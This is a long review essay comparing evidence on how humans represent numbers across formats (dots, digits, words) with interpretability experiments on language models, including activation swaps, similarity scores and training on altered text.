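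About 16 percent of the neurons responded selectively to a particular number of dots, and 3 percent to a particular digit. Only six neurons did both, compared with about three expected by chance, and four of the six preferred the same number in each format. Dot neurons responded less the further a number was from their preferred one, whereas digit neurons responded weakly to all digits except their preferred one, however close. A classifier using the dot neurons was right 66 percent of the time and usually confused neighbouring numbers. A classifier using the digit neurons was right 39 percent of the time, where chance is 20 percent, and its errors hardly depended on how far apart the numbers were.

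A later study used more patients and a wider range of numbers. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, analysed 801 neurons from 17 patients who judged whether numbers from 0 to 9 were odd or even. They found 121 neurons selective for dots and 15 for digits. Five were selective for both, which is not significantly more than expected by chance, and only two of these preferred the same number in both formats. They concluded that format-independent number detectors are unlikely to exist in this part of the brain.

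These studies are the clearest evidence against a common code in the strict sense. In the medial temporal lobe, the coding of digits looks more like McCloskey's exact code than Dehaene's number line. Faint distance effects remain, which Kutter and colleagues (2018) take as a sign that digits originally got their meaning from sets. However, the studies found very few digit neurons, so a small shared population would be hard to detect. The triple-code model also places the quantity code in the parietal lobe, so similar recordings from there would be a much better test of the model.

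### Symbolic estrangement

The conflicting results may be compatible if digits are closely linked to quantities at first and the link weakens over time, which psychologists call symbolic estrangement. A child learning what "5" means may think of five things, but after years of arithmetic the digit is connected mainly to other digits, and thinking of the quantity becomes unnecessary.

Nakai, Girard and colleagues (2023), in *Cortical representations of numbers and nonsymbolic quantities expand and segregate in children*, looked for a shared code in 43 five-year-olds and 46 eight-year-olds. The children watched blocks of dots or digits in which the number either stayed the same or changed. A classifier learned to distinguish the two kinds of block in one format and was then tested on the other. In the five-year-olds, the classifier transferred in both directions in part of the right parietal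 lobe. In the eight-year-olds, it did not transfer anywhere in the brain, although classification within each format improved with age. Transfer between dots and letters failed in the five-year-olds, so the result was not a general effect of repetition.

The experiment compared different children instead of following the same ones as they grew. The classifier also recognised only whether a number was changing, not which number it was, so the shared pattern might reflect a response to changes in quantity rather than a code that distinguishes individual numbers.

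Among the adults Wilkey and colleagues tested, those with better mathematics scores tended to have less transfer between dots and digits, with rank correlations of −0.27 in the left parietal lobe and −0.32 in the right. The correlation on the right was only just significant, and the researchers did not correct for multiple tests. But Bulthé and colleagues had found a similar correlation of −0.23 in 63 people. Skill with numbers may therefore go with less sharing across formats, the opposite of what one would expect if sharing indicated understanding.

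If the formats have separated by the age of eight, estrangement doesn't explain why classifiers transfer between them in university students. The tasks may account for the difference, since the students had to identify or compare the numbers while the children only watched. However, the adults in Piazza's adaptation experiment also only watched. The review *Developmental Dyscalculia in Relation to Individual Differences in Mathematical Abilities* suggests another possibility, that schools emphasise different symbolic skills as children get older, so tests of older children measure something less closely related to quantity.

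### Digits as a network of associations

The psychologist Attila Krajcsi goes further and suggests that adults do not use the analog quantity code for digits even when they compare them. Garsmeur, Morand and Knops (2026) describe his theory in *Dissociation of Size and Distance Effect in Numerical Magnitude Comparison*. Krajcsi proposes a discrete semantic system in which numbers are connected nodes in a network, much like words in the mental dictionary. In this account, the size effect occurs because people see larger numbers less often and so take longer to process them. The distance effect occurs because nearby numbers have stronger connections and interfere with each other more. The analog code handles only dots and other sets.

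Both theories predict both effects, so their presence can't decide between them. Krajcsi noticed that the theories differ over how the effects should be related. Suppose people compare numbers on a compressed scale, and write *d* for the difference between two numbers and *s* for their sum. The ratio of the larger to the smaller is then (*s* + *d*)/(*s* − *d*), and if response time falls with the logarithm of this ratio,

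response time = *a* − *b* log[(*s* + *d*)/(*s* − *d*)] ≈ *a* − 2*bd*/*s*

The approximation holds when *d* is small compared with *s*. Each extra unit of distance makes a person faster by about 2*b*/*s*, and each extra unit of size makes them slower by about 2*bd*/*s*². Both effects grow with *b*, which varies between people, so someone with a large distance effect should also have a large size effect. The distance slope is negative and the size slope is positive, so the two slopes should have a strong negative correlation. If the distance effect instead comes from association and the size effect from frequency, there is no reason for them to be correlated.

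Krajcsi found correlations of −0.88 and −0.96 for dots, but only −0.11 and −0.13 for digits. Garsmeur and colleagues repeated the test with less familiar numbers because single digits might be too well practised to show the effect.

| Numbers compared | Participants | Correlation for dots | Correlation for symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 to 99, each against 55 | 33 | −0.65 | −0.01 |
| 1 to 9 (dots in multiples of five) | 44 | −0.81 | −0.19 |
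| Decimals from 0.01 to 0.98 | 44 | not tested | +0.40 |

The correlation for decimals was significant, but in the wrong direction for a compressed scale. It came from pairs with different first decimals, where people were unexpectedly slower when the numbers were further apart.

This supports Krajcsi's view, but a missing correlation is weak evidence if one of the effects is barely present. In the first experiment, only 6 of the 33 participants had a significant size effect for two-digit numbers. Garsmeur and colleagues also found that the effects were correlated in a subsample who clearly showed both, so some adults may use the quantity code for symbols while others do not. Children seem to vary in a similar way. *Trajectories of Symbolic and Nonsymbolic Magnitude Processing in the First Year* cites research in which only 30 percent of children had a reliable ratio effect for symbols, and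 having one for dots did not predict having one for symbols.

The fMRI study *Symbols Are Special* reaches a similar view, suggesting that the system for number symbols might resemble "a conceptual network or mental lexicon". It proposes that people understand "3" largely through its exact relations with other symbols, such as coming after "2" and before "4".

### What format-independence can show about a transformer

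The human evidence supports some common processing of digits, words and dots, particularly in the parietal lobe and in tasks where people must compare numbers, but not a single code that every format activates automatically. The second step of the five-step argument, that people have a format-independent quantity code, is therefore true at most in a weaker form than the argument requires.

That weakens "shared across formats" as a test of whether a network is humanlike. A feature that treated all formats identically might be less humanlike than one that treated them somewhat differently. The partial overlap de Varda and colleagues found between units for digits and units for words may therefore be closer to what happens in people. But almost any system that handles two formats will have some overlap, so partial overlap is not a good test either.

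The formats a study compares also matter, because most of the dispute about humans concerns digits and dots, whereas a language model trained only on text deals mainly with digits and words. The human evidence of sharing is better for digits and words, as in the EEG experiment. But people could connect "7" with "seven" by naming the digit, or through a network of symbols, as easily as through a quantity code. A language model that shares a feature between the two formats would therefore resemble people in a way that doesn't require a quantity code.

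If Krajcsi is right, the account of adult digit knowledge becomes quite similar to the co-occurrence account of transformers. Valério and colleagues, who favour a number line, describe the rival theory as one in which numbers that co-occur more often develop stronger associations. A language model that learned its digits from co-occurrence might then be humanlike for a reason unrelated to a format-independent sense of quantity. The likeness would still be incomplete, because people also have a code for the number of things they see or hear, and children seem to connect it with digits before the two become separate.

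A more demanding comparison would test whether the overlap between representations of digits and quantities varies in networks as it does in people. In people, the two seem to overlap more when they compare numbers than when they only see them, and the overlap may shrink with practice. Researchers could look for both patterns in a network that processes images as well as text, by measuring transfer between dots and digits across tasks and stages of training.

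## Whether different formats use the same internal code in a model

Experimenters can take the activity that one format produces in a transformer and copy it into a network that is processing another format, a test they cannot run on a person. Whether the formats share a code depends on what "sharing" means, and Juan and colleagues distinguish three possibilities.

Two formats may share the same directions, so that a typed 7 and a 7 in a picture change the residual stream in the same way. They may instead share only an arrangement, with 7 close to 8 and far from 2 in both formats, but along different directions in each. Or their activations may look alike only because the network is about to write the same digit for both.

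The difference between directions and arrangement is easiest to see in an imaginary network that holds each number in two entries.

| Number | From text | From images, same directions | From images, same arrangement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 4 | (4, 0) | (4, 0) | (0, 4) |

In every column, 1 and 2 are one unit apart, and 1 and 4 are three units apart. But a later layer that reads only the first entry would work for text and for the third column. In the last column, it would get zero for every image.

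### What similarity scores leave out

Researchers often compare formats with a similarity score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed a widely used one, centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let each row of a matrix *X* hold the internal state for one number in the first format, and each row of *Y* the state for the same number in the second, after subtracting the average state from each. In its linear form, the score is

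CKA = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotating the second format replaces *Y* with *YQ*, where *Q* is a rotation matrix. This leaves all three terms the same size, so the score doesn't change. In the example above, text has a perfect score of 1 with both versions of the images. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a score that could match networks trained from different starting points, and for that purpose it helps to ignore rotation. They also called measuring similarity "an ill-defined problem", because it is unclear which aspects of a representation a score should capture.

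*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, can mislead. The researchers fitted a linear map from one language model's states to another's, then applied a random rotation to the map. The rotated map predicted held-out states less accurately than guessing their average, but the CKA score stayed the same. A rule that accepted a map if either its predictions or its CKA score looked good enough wrongly accepted 12 of 20 control cases.

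Similar representations also do not show that networks reason alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 reasoning problems and found that the models' representations were most alike on the problems where reasoning failed. They suggest that hard problems spread a network's attention thinly over the text, which makes different networks' states look alike even if the networks have learned different strategies.

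Swapping parts of the network's internal state between inputs can distinguish cases that a similarity score can't. Suppose that, in the imaginary network, swapping the first entry of the state between two text problems swaps their answers. Experimenters can then swap the first entry between an image of 1 and an image of 4. If images use the same directions as text, the answer for the image of 1 changes to 4. If images only arrange the numbers in the same way, along different directions, both first entries are zero and the answer stays the same. To test whether the effect only reflects the upcoming output, experimenters can change parts of the state that don't affect the next token, or use two tasks with different kinds of answer.

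### Swapping answers in text and images

Juan and colleagues gave Gemma 4 12B every addition of two whole numbers with a sum of at most 99, and every subtraction of whole numbers up to 99 with a result of zero or more. The problems appeared as text and as images of black characters on a white background. Gemma had to write the answer with no intermediate steps. The comparisons between text and images used only problems it solved in both formats.

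The experimenters recorded the residual stream after layer 43 of 48, at the last position before the answer. Keeping Gemma's weights fixed, they used gradient descent to find 22 directions along which a swap would change the answer. The swap is

**h**′ = **h**₁ + *R*(*R*ᵀ**h**₂ − *R*ᵀ**h**₁)

Here **h**₁ is the state to be changed, from a problem such as 17 + 35, and **h**₂ is the state from a problem with a different answer, such as 71. The columns of *R* are the 22 directions, so *R*ᵀ**h** gives a state's coordinates along them. The formula replaces the 22 coordinates of **h**₁ with those of **h**₂ and leaves the other 3,818 dimensions unchanged. Juan and colleagues chose 22 because it was the smallest number they tried that kept at least 90 percent of the effect of 32 directions in every condition.

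They learned separate directions for addition in text, subtraction in text, addition in images and subtraction in images. To find out whether text and images use the same directions, they took those learned from text and used them to swap two image problems, and did the reverse for images. They scored each test against the success of the format's own directions and of random ones:

recovery = (borrowed − random) / (own − random)

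Recovery averaged 53.2 percent when the format changed from text to image but the operation stayed the same. It was higher, at 77.3 percent, when directions were borrowed between addition and subtraction within one format, so changing the format lowered recovery more than changing the operation did.

They then tested for a common arrangement. They took the change in coordinates between two answers in text, say from 52 to 71, and looked for one rotation *Q* and one scale α that would turn such changes into the corresponding changes in images:

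Δ**z**(image) ≈ α*Q* Δ**z**(text)

They fitted *Q* and α on some problems, then added the converted changes to image states on other problems. The table gives the recovery for each method.

| Method | Addition, text to image | Subtraction, text to image | Addition, image to text | Subtraction, image to text | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed directions | 30% | 53% | 60% | 69% | 53.2% |
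| Fitted rotation | 53% | 81% | 70% | 83% | 71.8% |
| Fitted rotation and scale | 79% | 98% | 95% | 93% | 91.4% |
| Any linear map | 89% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 96.3% |

The scale from text to images was about 0.65, which means the states for different numbers lie closer together when Gemma reads them from images. A random rotation recovered almost nothing. An unrestricted linear map, which can also stretch and skew, did only slightly better than rotation and scale, so the two arrangements must be very similar.

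The rise from 53.2 to 91.4 percent reflects both the rotation and the use of directions learned from images. In the first test, the experimenters used only directions borrowed from text to find the number in an image state. In the second, they fitted a rotation and wrote the converted change along directions already learned from images. The higher figure therefore shows that changes in text predict changes in images if one already knows where Gemma keeps the number in each.

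The need for a rotation also doesn't show that the directions differ. The search for each set of 22 directions starts from random axes, so two sets could span exactly the same subspace and still need a rotation to match their coordinates. This is probably why scaling without rotation recovered under 1 percent, even though borrowed directions recovered more than half. The evidence for different directions comes from the borrowing test, and it is mixed. Juan and colleagues conclude that the formats do not use the same directions, but the formats evidently share some.

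Similar geometry was also not enough for full control. With only a few of the best-matched directions, the predicted changes resembled the true ones about as closely as they ever did, but reaching 95 percent of the full effect on Gemma's answers took 16 to 19 of the 22 directions.

### The number behind the next digit

A shared output could explain the results so far, because Gemma writes answers one digit at a time and layer 43 is near the end of the model. Juan and colleagues therefore separated the directions that affect the next digit from those that do not.

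A transformer scores each digit by taking the dot product of its final state with a vector for that digit. Only the differences between scores affect which digit ranks highest, and ten vectors have at most nine independent differences. The experimenters rotated their 22 directions to isolate nine that capture all the overlap with the differences between digit vectors. The other 13 are at right angles to those differences, so a change along them does not directly affect which digit Gemma favours. When the experimenters removed the nine digit-scoring directions from the learned subspace, swaps produced the intended answer less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 34 to 79 percent when they removed nine random dimensions instead.

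The 13 hidden directions still contained information about the answer. Juan and colleagues fitted a rotation and scale between conditions using 80 of the 100 possible answers. They converted the states for the remaining 20 answers and looked for the nearest match in the other condition. The match was correct 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent by chance. Shuffling the numbers before fitting reduced accuracy to chance. The 20 answers were held out only from this fit, since the search for the 22 directions had already used them.

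Chance, at 5 percent, is too weak a baseline for this result. Random sets of 13 hidden directions reached 38.3 percent, so information about the number is spread widely through the residual stream, and the learned directions hold more of it but not all. If the 20 answers are a random selection, someone who knew only the last digit of each answer and guessed among the candidates that match it would also be right about 45 percent of the time. The learned directions must therefore hold more than the last digit, but less than the comparison with chance suggests.

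Changing the hidden directions alone rarely changed the whole answer, so Juan and colleagues tested whether they affect the second digit. They combined the nine output-facing coordinates from a problem with the answer 52 with the 13 hidden coordinates from one with the answer 57. Gemma still wrote 5 first, with a probability of about 97 percent. In a separate run, they supplied the shared first digit, and the most likely second digit matched the answer that the hidden coordinates came from in 77.6 percent of cases. Gemma had evidently worked out the second digit before writing the first, and kept it in directions that the scores for the first digit do not reveal.

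This is strong evidence against the simplest output explanation, that text and images look alike only because the next digit is the same. It doesn't rule out a looser version, in which the hidden directions hold a plan for the rest of the written answer. When the two sources differed in both digits, as with 52 and 67, the most common result was a hybrid such as 57, with the first digit from the output-facing coordinates and the second from the hidden ones. The swaps therefore show only that the hidden directions control a digit still to come. When Gemma was asked just to repeat a number such as 43, the hidden directions were arranged much as they were during arithmetic. Juan and colleagues therefore call the hidden code a "latent numerical result state", which could describe either an abstract number or a number yet to be written.

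Results were similar with Ministral-3-14B, a multimodal model from another family, although the interventions controlled its answers less reliably. Swaps along 32 learned directions produced the intended full answer only 30 to 40 percent of the time, depending on the condition. The hidden directions identified 93 percent of unseen answers, compared with 72 percent for random hidden directions. Swapping the hidden coordinates raised the rate at which Ministral produced the other problem's second digit from 5 to 39 percent. The replication covered the hidden code and the delayed digit, but not the comparison between borrowed directions and fitted rotations.

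### A late site, and digits in both formats

The choice of layer 43 also limits what the experiment can show. Juan and colleagues used it because swaps worked well there. But any network that gives the same answer to two kinds of input must bring them together somewhere, and the last few layers before the answer are where we would most expect this.

Earlier processing seems to differ much more. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *Same Task, Different Circuits*, gave three vision-language models text and image versions of the same tasks, including arithmetic and counting. They located the attention heads and neurons that each model used for each version. On average, the two versions shared only 18 percent of these components. The overlap was close to zero where the models processed the text or image, 12 percent where they processed the question, and 38 percent at the position where they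 produced the answer.

Different components can still do the same job, so Nikankin and colleagues also swapped parts between the text and image circuits. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer were interchangeable, but those that processed the content were not. Internal states for images came to resemble those for text only in later layers, too late for the rest of the network to make full use of them. Copying these later image states back into earlier layers improved accuracy on images enough to close about a third of the gap with text. The shared form was evidently useful to the models, which suggests that it is more than a by-product of writing the answer.

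Gemma's shared arrangement may also have a simpler explanation in character recognition, because its images contained printed digits. Both conditions therefore used the same notation, once as characters and once as pixels. A system that only recognised the characters and passed them on would represent both alike without any sense of quantity. Comparing digits with dots would be a harder test. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) uses probes at each stage of vision-language models to find where the number of objects in an image can be read off. But probes don't test whether an intervention derived from dots would also work on digits.

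### Exchanging states between digits and words

Other experiments come closer to comparing digits with number words. Wu and colleagues took the difference between "three" and "two" from English sentences, and it changed digit equations with no adjustment except scaling. This is evidence that digits and words share some directions. Lan and colleagues report that the circuit they found in number sequences also affects Spanish number words. But removing a component shows only that both formats need it, since one attention head can carry digits along one direction and words along another.

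In the most informative experiment, from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht and colleagues exchanged states between sums in digits, such as "6+8=", and questions in words, such as "What month is six months after August?" August is the eighth month, so if Llama 3.1 8B turns the question into an addition, it should reach 14 before converting this to February. The researchers learned a subspace for each task using the same method as Juan and colleagues, joined the two, and copied a state's coordinates in the joint subspace from one task to the other without fitting a rotation.

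Copying states between prompts worked best after layer 18 of 32. Copying them from digit sums into questions about months made Llama name the predicted month about as often as it normally answered such questions correctly. In the opposite direction, copying from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum made it write 14. Copying in this direction produced either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 higher, such as 114, in more than 60 percent of cases. The copied states also differed for 9 and 21, although both correspond to September.

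A shared output is a less plausible explanation for this result than for Gemma's. Llama would have answered the original question with "February", but the copied state made it write a number and never made a month more likely. The site is also much earlier in the network. Because the researchers copied coordinates without rotating them, the result is evidence that the formats share directions as well as an arrangement.

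Copying the state still does not quite test whether "six" and "6" have the same code. The copied state holds the sum, after Llama has combined the number word with the month, and the two inputs might have had separate codes until then. The weekday results were also less clear, because Llama seemed to treat Monday as 5 instead of 1, and the researchers could not fully explain why. They studied only one language model in detail, so the difference between Llama's common directions and Gemma's partly different ones may come from the models, the layers or the formats compared.

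The neurons that repaired failed problems in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* may simply have supplied the answer. *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?* (Cheng et al., 2025) avoided this ambiguity by copying internal states from problems written with letters, such as *x* and *y*, into numerical problems that required a different operation. Llama 3 8B's answer changed to the one the copied operation would give. Because the original problems contained no numbers, the copied states must have carried the operation. Sharing an operation across formats is different from sharing a code for a number such as seven.

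Probes give less direct evidence. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, one linear probe estimated magnitude in both decimal and scientific notation. This doesn't establish that the two notations use the same direction, because a probe fitted to both at once can add together two separate codes, one for each. Ruling that out would require the kind of transfer test that researchers used with brain scans.

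*When Meanings Meet* (2026) describes a method that copies a network's state for an ordinary concept, such as a mill, from one translation prompt into another with different languages. The same method could test number formats by taking the state for "siete" from a Spanish-to-English translation prompt and inserting it into a prompt that turns English number words into digits. If the network then wrote 7, the formats would share a code that did not depend on arithmetic.

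### A shared concept or a learned translation

If two formats have the same arrangement in different directions, a defender of the conceptual view can still count them as one concept, because a rotation preserves every distance and angle. On Benacerraf's view that a number is its position in a structure, the particular directions would matter no more than the sounds of "seven" and "siete". Juan and colleagues also found that the rotations could be combined. To get from addition in text to subtraction in images, they could apply one rotation for the format and then another for the operation. Averaged over all the cases that changed both, the combined rotations recovered 79.9 percent of the effect, almost as much as the 80.7 percent from rotations fitted directly. We would not expect this if the formats used unrelated codes.

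The opposing argument is that the experimenters supplied the rotation. A rotation in 22 dimensions has 231 adjustable quantities, and they set these using matched problems whose answers they knew. The result does not show that Gemma performs the rotation itself. Mikolov and colleagues aligned English and Spanish words with one matrix, although the embeddings came from separately trained networks with no shared internal code. Two codes for the same things can have similar arrangements because both reflect the same regularities in text, or because both must support the same answers.

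This objection matters most for the argument from economy. A comparison method that reads particular directions can't use a rotated code unless another component first rotates it into those directions. Without that component, the network would need a separate method for each format and would save nothing. If the component exists, whether it supports the conceptual view depends on what it converts the code into. The triple-code model includes a direct route between digits and words that bypasses quantity, and a network could similarly convert pictures of digits into the code for typed digits without representing the quantity either stands for. In the imaginary network, the component would only have to move the second entry into the first.

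The 53 percent recovery with borrowed directions doesn't establish that text and images share an internal code. Gemma must use the same output-facing directions to write a given digit in either format, which probably accounts for part of the recovery. When Juan and colleagues used the directions learned from text addition on a task that only repeated a single digit, swaps still changed the digit about half the time. A more direct test would use the hidden directions learned from text, without rotation, to redirect the second digit of an answer to an image problem. Success would show that Gemma reads part of the number in the same way in both formats, apart from the digit it is about to write.

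A test of quantity would also need formats that differ more, and answers that are not numbers. Experimenters could show a vision-language model a picture of dots and ask whether Anna, who has one apple per dot, or Ben, who has "five", has more. They would measure how the middle-layer activations change between three dots and seven dots, then add that change to the activations for a question that gives Anna's apples as a number word. If the model's answer switched from Ben to Anna without a fitted rotation, neither a shared digit nor character recognition could explain the switch.

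## What happens to number features when text statistics are altered

Swapping activations in a trained network can show how it uses a number feature, but not how it learned the feature. Researchers can investigate that by training new networks on text with one regularity removed at a time. Fu, Zhou and colleagues did this in *Convergent Evolution*, the most direct test so far of where number features come from. They studied the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999, each a single token in the Llama 3 vocabulary they used.

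### Spikes and separable classes

Embeddings can be periodic in a weak sense or a strong one. In the weak sense, they contain some pattern that repeats every *T* numbers. To look for it, Fu and colleagues compute

**F**(*T*) = (1/√*N*) Σ **e**(*n*) exp(−2π*i* *n*/*T*)

where **e**(*n*) is the embedding of *n* and *N* is 1,000. If the squared length of **F**(*T*), called the power, is much larger than at neighbouring periods, the embeddings have a spike at *T*. The peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in word embeddings and language models are spikes of this kind.

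In the strong sense, a linear probe can sort the numbers by their remainder after division by *T*. For *T* = 10 the remainder is the last digit, so the probe must put 7, 17 and 27 in one class and 8, 18 and 28 in another. Fu and colleagues score the probe with Cohen's kappa, which discounts lucky guesses:

κ = (accuracy − 1/*T*) / (1 − 1/*T*)

They multiply this by 100, so 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

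They proved that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for separable classes. It is necessary because the total power at *T*, *T*/2, *T*/3 and so on equals *N* times the variance between the class averages. If that power is zero, all ten last digits have the same average embedding, so logistic regression, the probe they used, has no difference to learn from. They state this for every linear probe, which is slightly too strong. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 are at −1, 0, 1 and 0 on a line, the even and odd numbers both average zero, but a cut at 0.5 still classifies three of the four correctly.

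For the second half, they constructed an embedding with a single entry. Let *r* be a number's last digit and *m* the number of complete tens in it, so that 27 has *r* = 7 and *m* = 2. Then

*e*(*n*) = *Ar* + *Bm*

With *A* = 1, a small *B* and a large *B* give very different arrangements.

| Number | *B* = 0.001 | *B* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.000 | 7 |
| 8 | 8.000 | 8 |
| 17 | 7.001 | 27 |
| 18 | 8.001 | 28 |
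| 27 | 7.002 | 47 |

When *B* is small, all hundred numbers that end in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and nine cuts separate the ten last digits. When *B* is large, the numbers are in their ordinary order, and any ten in a row include every last digit. A linear probe can cut the line into at most ten pieces, so it identifies the last digit correctly for at most 10.9 percent of the numbers. The spike has the same height in both cases because *B* raises the average for every last digit equally. The large-*B* arrangement is close to an ordinary number line, so a poor last-digit score doesn't mean that the embeddings lack information about size.

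### Removing regularities from the text

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They kept the network and training method the same but changed the data in several ways.

The harshest alteration replaced every number token with one drawn at random, in proportion to how often each number occurs in the whole collection. A milder one kept the words and replaced each text's numbers with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. A list might still count 1, 2, 3, but "a week has 7 days" could become "a week has 340 days". The remaining conditions kept the tokens unchanged but limited what the network could use. Some cut the text into short windows, and others blocked attention so that no visible stretch of text contained more than one, two or eight number tokens.

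| Training condition | Last-digit score (κ × 100) | Last digits right |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, 1,024 tokens at a time | 85.4 | 87% |
| At most eight numbers per stretch | 77.2 | 79% |
| At most two numbers per stretch | 53.0 | 58% |
| One number per stretch | 45.0 | 51% |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 | 75% |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 | 57% |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 | 53% |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 | 47% |
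| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 | 36% |
| Numbers redrawn at random | chance | 10% |

The spikes at 2, 5 and 10 remained after every alteration, including the random redrawing. The redrawn text preserves writers' preference for round numbers, so a spike requires only that the embeddings reflect how common each number is.

The last-digit classes depend on much more. When each stretch of text contains only one number, the network can connect numbers with nearby words but not with each other, and its score falls to about half. When numbers are swapped, the network can learn from runs of numbers but not from the words around them, and its score falls to a third. Co-occurrence with words and co-occurrence with other numbers evidently both contribute.

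Worse language modelling alone probably does not explain how altering the text changed the number features. A network trained on windows of two tokens can use only one neighbouring token, so it must be a very poor language model, yet its last-digit classes were better than those of the network with full context and swapped numbers. English ordinals may be part of the reason, since "st" follows 21 and 31 while "nd" follows 22 and 32. If so, some of the structure comes from a spelling rule and has little to do with amounts.

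The condition with one number per stretch resembles the test in which Karkada and colleagues erased every pairing of two months and still recovered the circle of months from other words. Less of the number structure was recovered, but the comparison is a little unfair. The tokenizer splits long numbers into pieces of up to three digits, and the attention block separated those pieces too, so some of the lost structure may have come from links between pieces of the same number.

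Fu and colleagues also trained two of the networks further on six-digit and nine-digit addition. The network trained on the original text learned faster than the one trained on text with redrawn numbers. This fits the idea that the classes are useful, although redrawing the numbers also removed everything else a network could learn about them from the text.

### What the drop in scores means

These results confirm an important part of the co-occurrence view. The classes disappeared when the text lost its regularities, so they did not come from the network's design or from the numerals themselves.

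However, the conceptual view predicts the same drop. Swapping numbers between texts removes evidence of what the numbers mean as well as the statistics of their use. A child who learned English from books where a week had 340 days and a hand had 62 fingers would not learn what "7" means. The third view, that text carries human number knowledge, also predicts the drop, because random numbers no longer reflect anyone's sense of amount. To separate the views, an experiment would have to change the contexts in which numbers appear while preserving their meanings.

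Fu and colleagues also didn't test whether training on the altered text still produced an embedding direction for numerical size, since they probed only for remainders. It might have, even when they redrew every number, because small numbers are more common than large ones and embeddings reflect frequency.

A low probe score does not always mean that the information is missing. On the original text, the probe found the last digit for 87 percent of numbers but the remainder after division by 5 for 71 percent, even though the last digit determines that remainder. To find the remainder, a linear probe has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7, for example, in the same class, and these are apparently too far apart in the embeddings.

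### The same text in other networks

The outcome also depended on the model's architecture. Two newer recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored 77.8 and 76.7 on last digits after training on the same original text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), an older design that reads one token after another, stayed at chance with either 4 or 12 layers. The LSTM's spike at 10 was even larger than the transformer's, but its representations of numbers with the same last digit varied so much along the relevant directions that the classes overlapped.

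Adding residual connections, the links that give a transformer its residual stream, raised the LSTM's score to 39 for last digits and 85 for odd and even. When Fu and colleagues trained the transformer with the common optimizer AdamW instead of the newer Muon, its last-digit score fell from 85.4 to 72.1, about as much as when they cut its context to 64 tokens.

Word2vec and a factored table of PMI values with negative entries set to zero scored 29.3 and 27.1 when given the same 10 billion tokens. Word counts can therefore produce some last-digit structure without a language model, but only about a third as much as the transformer developed.

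That weakens the strongest version of the co-occurrence view, which holds that a table of neighbours should explain almost all of the features. A defender can point out that a transformer with two-token windows learns only which token follows which, yet it still scored 40.6. Simple counts may contain more information than word2vec extracts, particularly if the table records word order. The gap between 40.6 and 85.4 is harder to attribute to pairs of neighbouring tokens.

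### Learning the classes from sums alone

A network can learn the same classes without ordinary text. Fu and colleagues trained new transformers only on addition problems. With problems of up to nine digits, the networks developed spikes at the expected periods, and probes identified the classes for 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly, with either optimizer. But the probes stayed near chance and the spikes varied between training runs when every number and sum fitted into a single token.

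The difference comes from carrying. Take 123,700 + 234,600 = 358,300, with three digits to a token. The last token of the answer is 300, because 700 + 600 passes 1,000 and starts again, as hours do on a clock. In general, each token of the answer satisfies

*c* = (*a* + *b* + carry) mod 1000

where "mod 1000" means the remainder after division by 1,000. Any period that divides 1,000 can help with this. If every sum fits into one token, nothing wraps round, and the network can use almost any code that keeps the numbers apart.

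Which periods appear depends on the number base. In six-digit addition, training in base 10 produced remainder classes for 2, 5 and 10, while base 15 produced them for 3, 5 and 15. Base 16 produced none, and its spikes fell at arbitrary periods. Fu and colleagues explain this with the Chinese remainder theorem. Knowing a number's remainder after division by 10 is equivalent to knowing its remainders for 2 and 5. The number 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 can't be split into smaller factors that have no common divisor. This explanation is incomplete, because whether a sum is odd or even depends only on whether the numbers being added are odd or even, so base 16 also contains a smaller problem.

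These networks had no human prose to imitate, so a last-digit feature is not by itself a sign of human influence beyond the choice of base ten. It also need not come from the words around numbers. Web text contains both sums and prose, so a large language model may have learned its features from both.

### What agreement between models shows

Fu and colleagues took their title from biology, where convergent evolution means that unrelated animals develop similar traits under similar pressures. Vertebrates and octopuses, for example, both developed eyes. Similar number features in many language models could also have separate causes, and they need not represent a shared concept.

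Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies in the number embeddings of eight language models, and the same 63 ranked highest in all of them. Other tokens showed no such agreement. But the models all learned from text in which the same numbers are common, and the redrawing experiment shows that this is enough to produce shared spikes. The agreement also has exceptions. According to *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 departs from the wave-like pattern, and Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters.

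Separable classes are better evidence than spikes, and Fu and colleagues found them in pretrained models ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). In all of these models, the classes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfectly separable. For division by 7, most of the models were at chance, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 84.4. The experiments on altered text don't explain DeepSeek-V3's score, because the 300-million-parameter networks in them never developed separable classes for 7.

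The broader theory that capable networks converge on one model of reality faces a similar measurement problem. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues corrected similarity scores for the agreement that shuffled data would give. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) recounts that, after this correction, larger models still agreed more about which items are nearest neighbours, but overall similarity largely stopped increasing with model size. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove this increase, so the question of overall convergence remains open. The distinction between nearest neighbours and overall similarity matters for numbers because two networks could agree that 6 and 8 are the nearest neighbours of 7 but disagree about whether 8 and 9 are closer together than 1 and 2, which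 is the kind of comparison the human size effect concerns.

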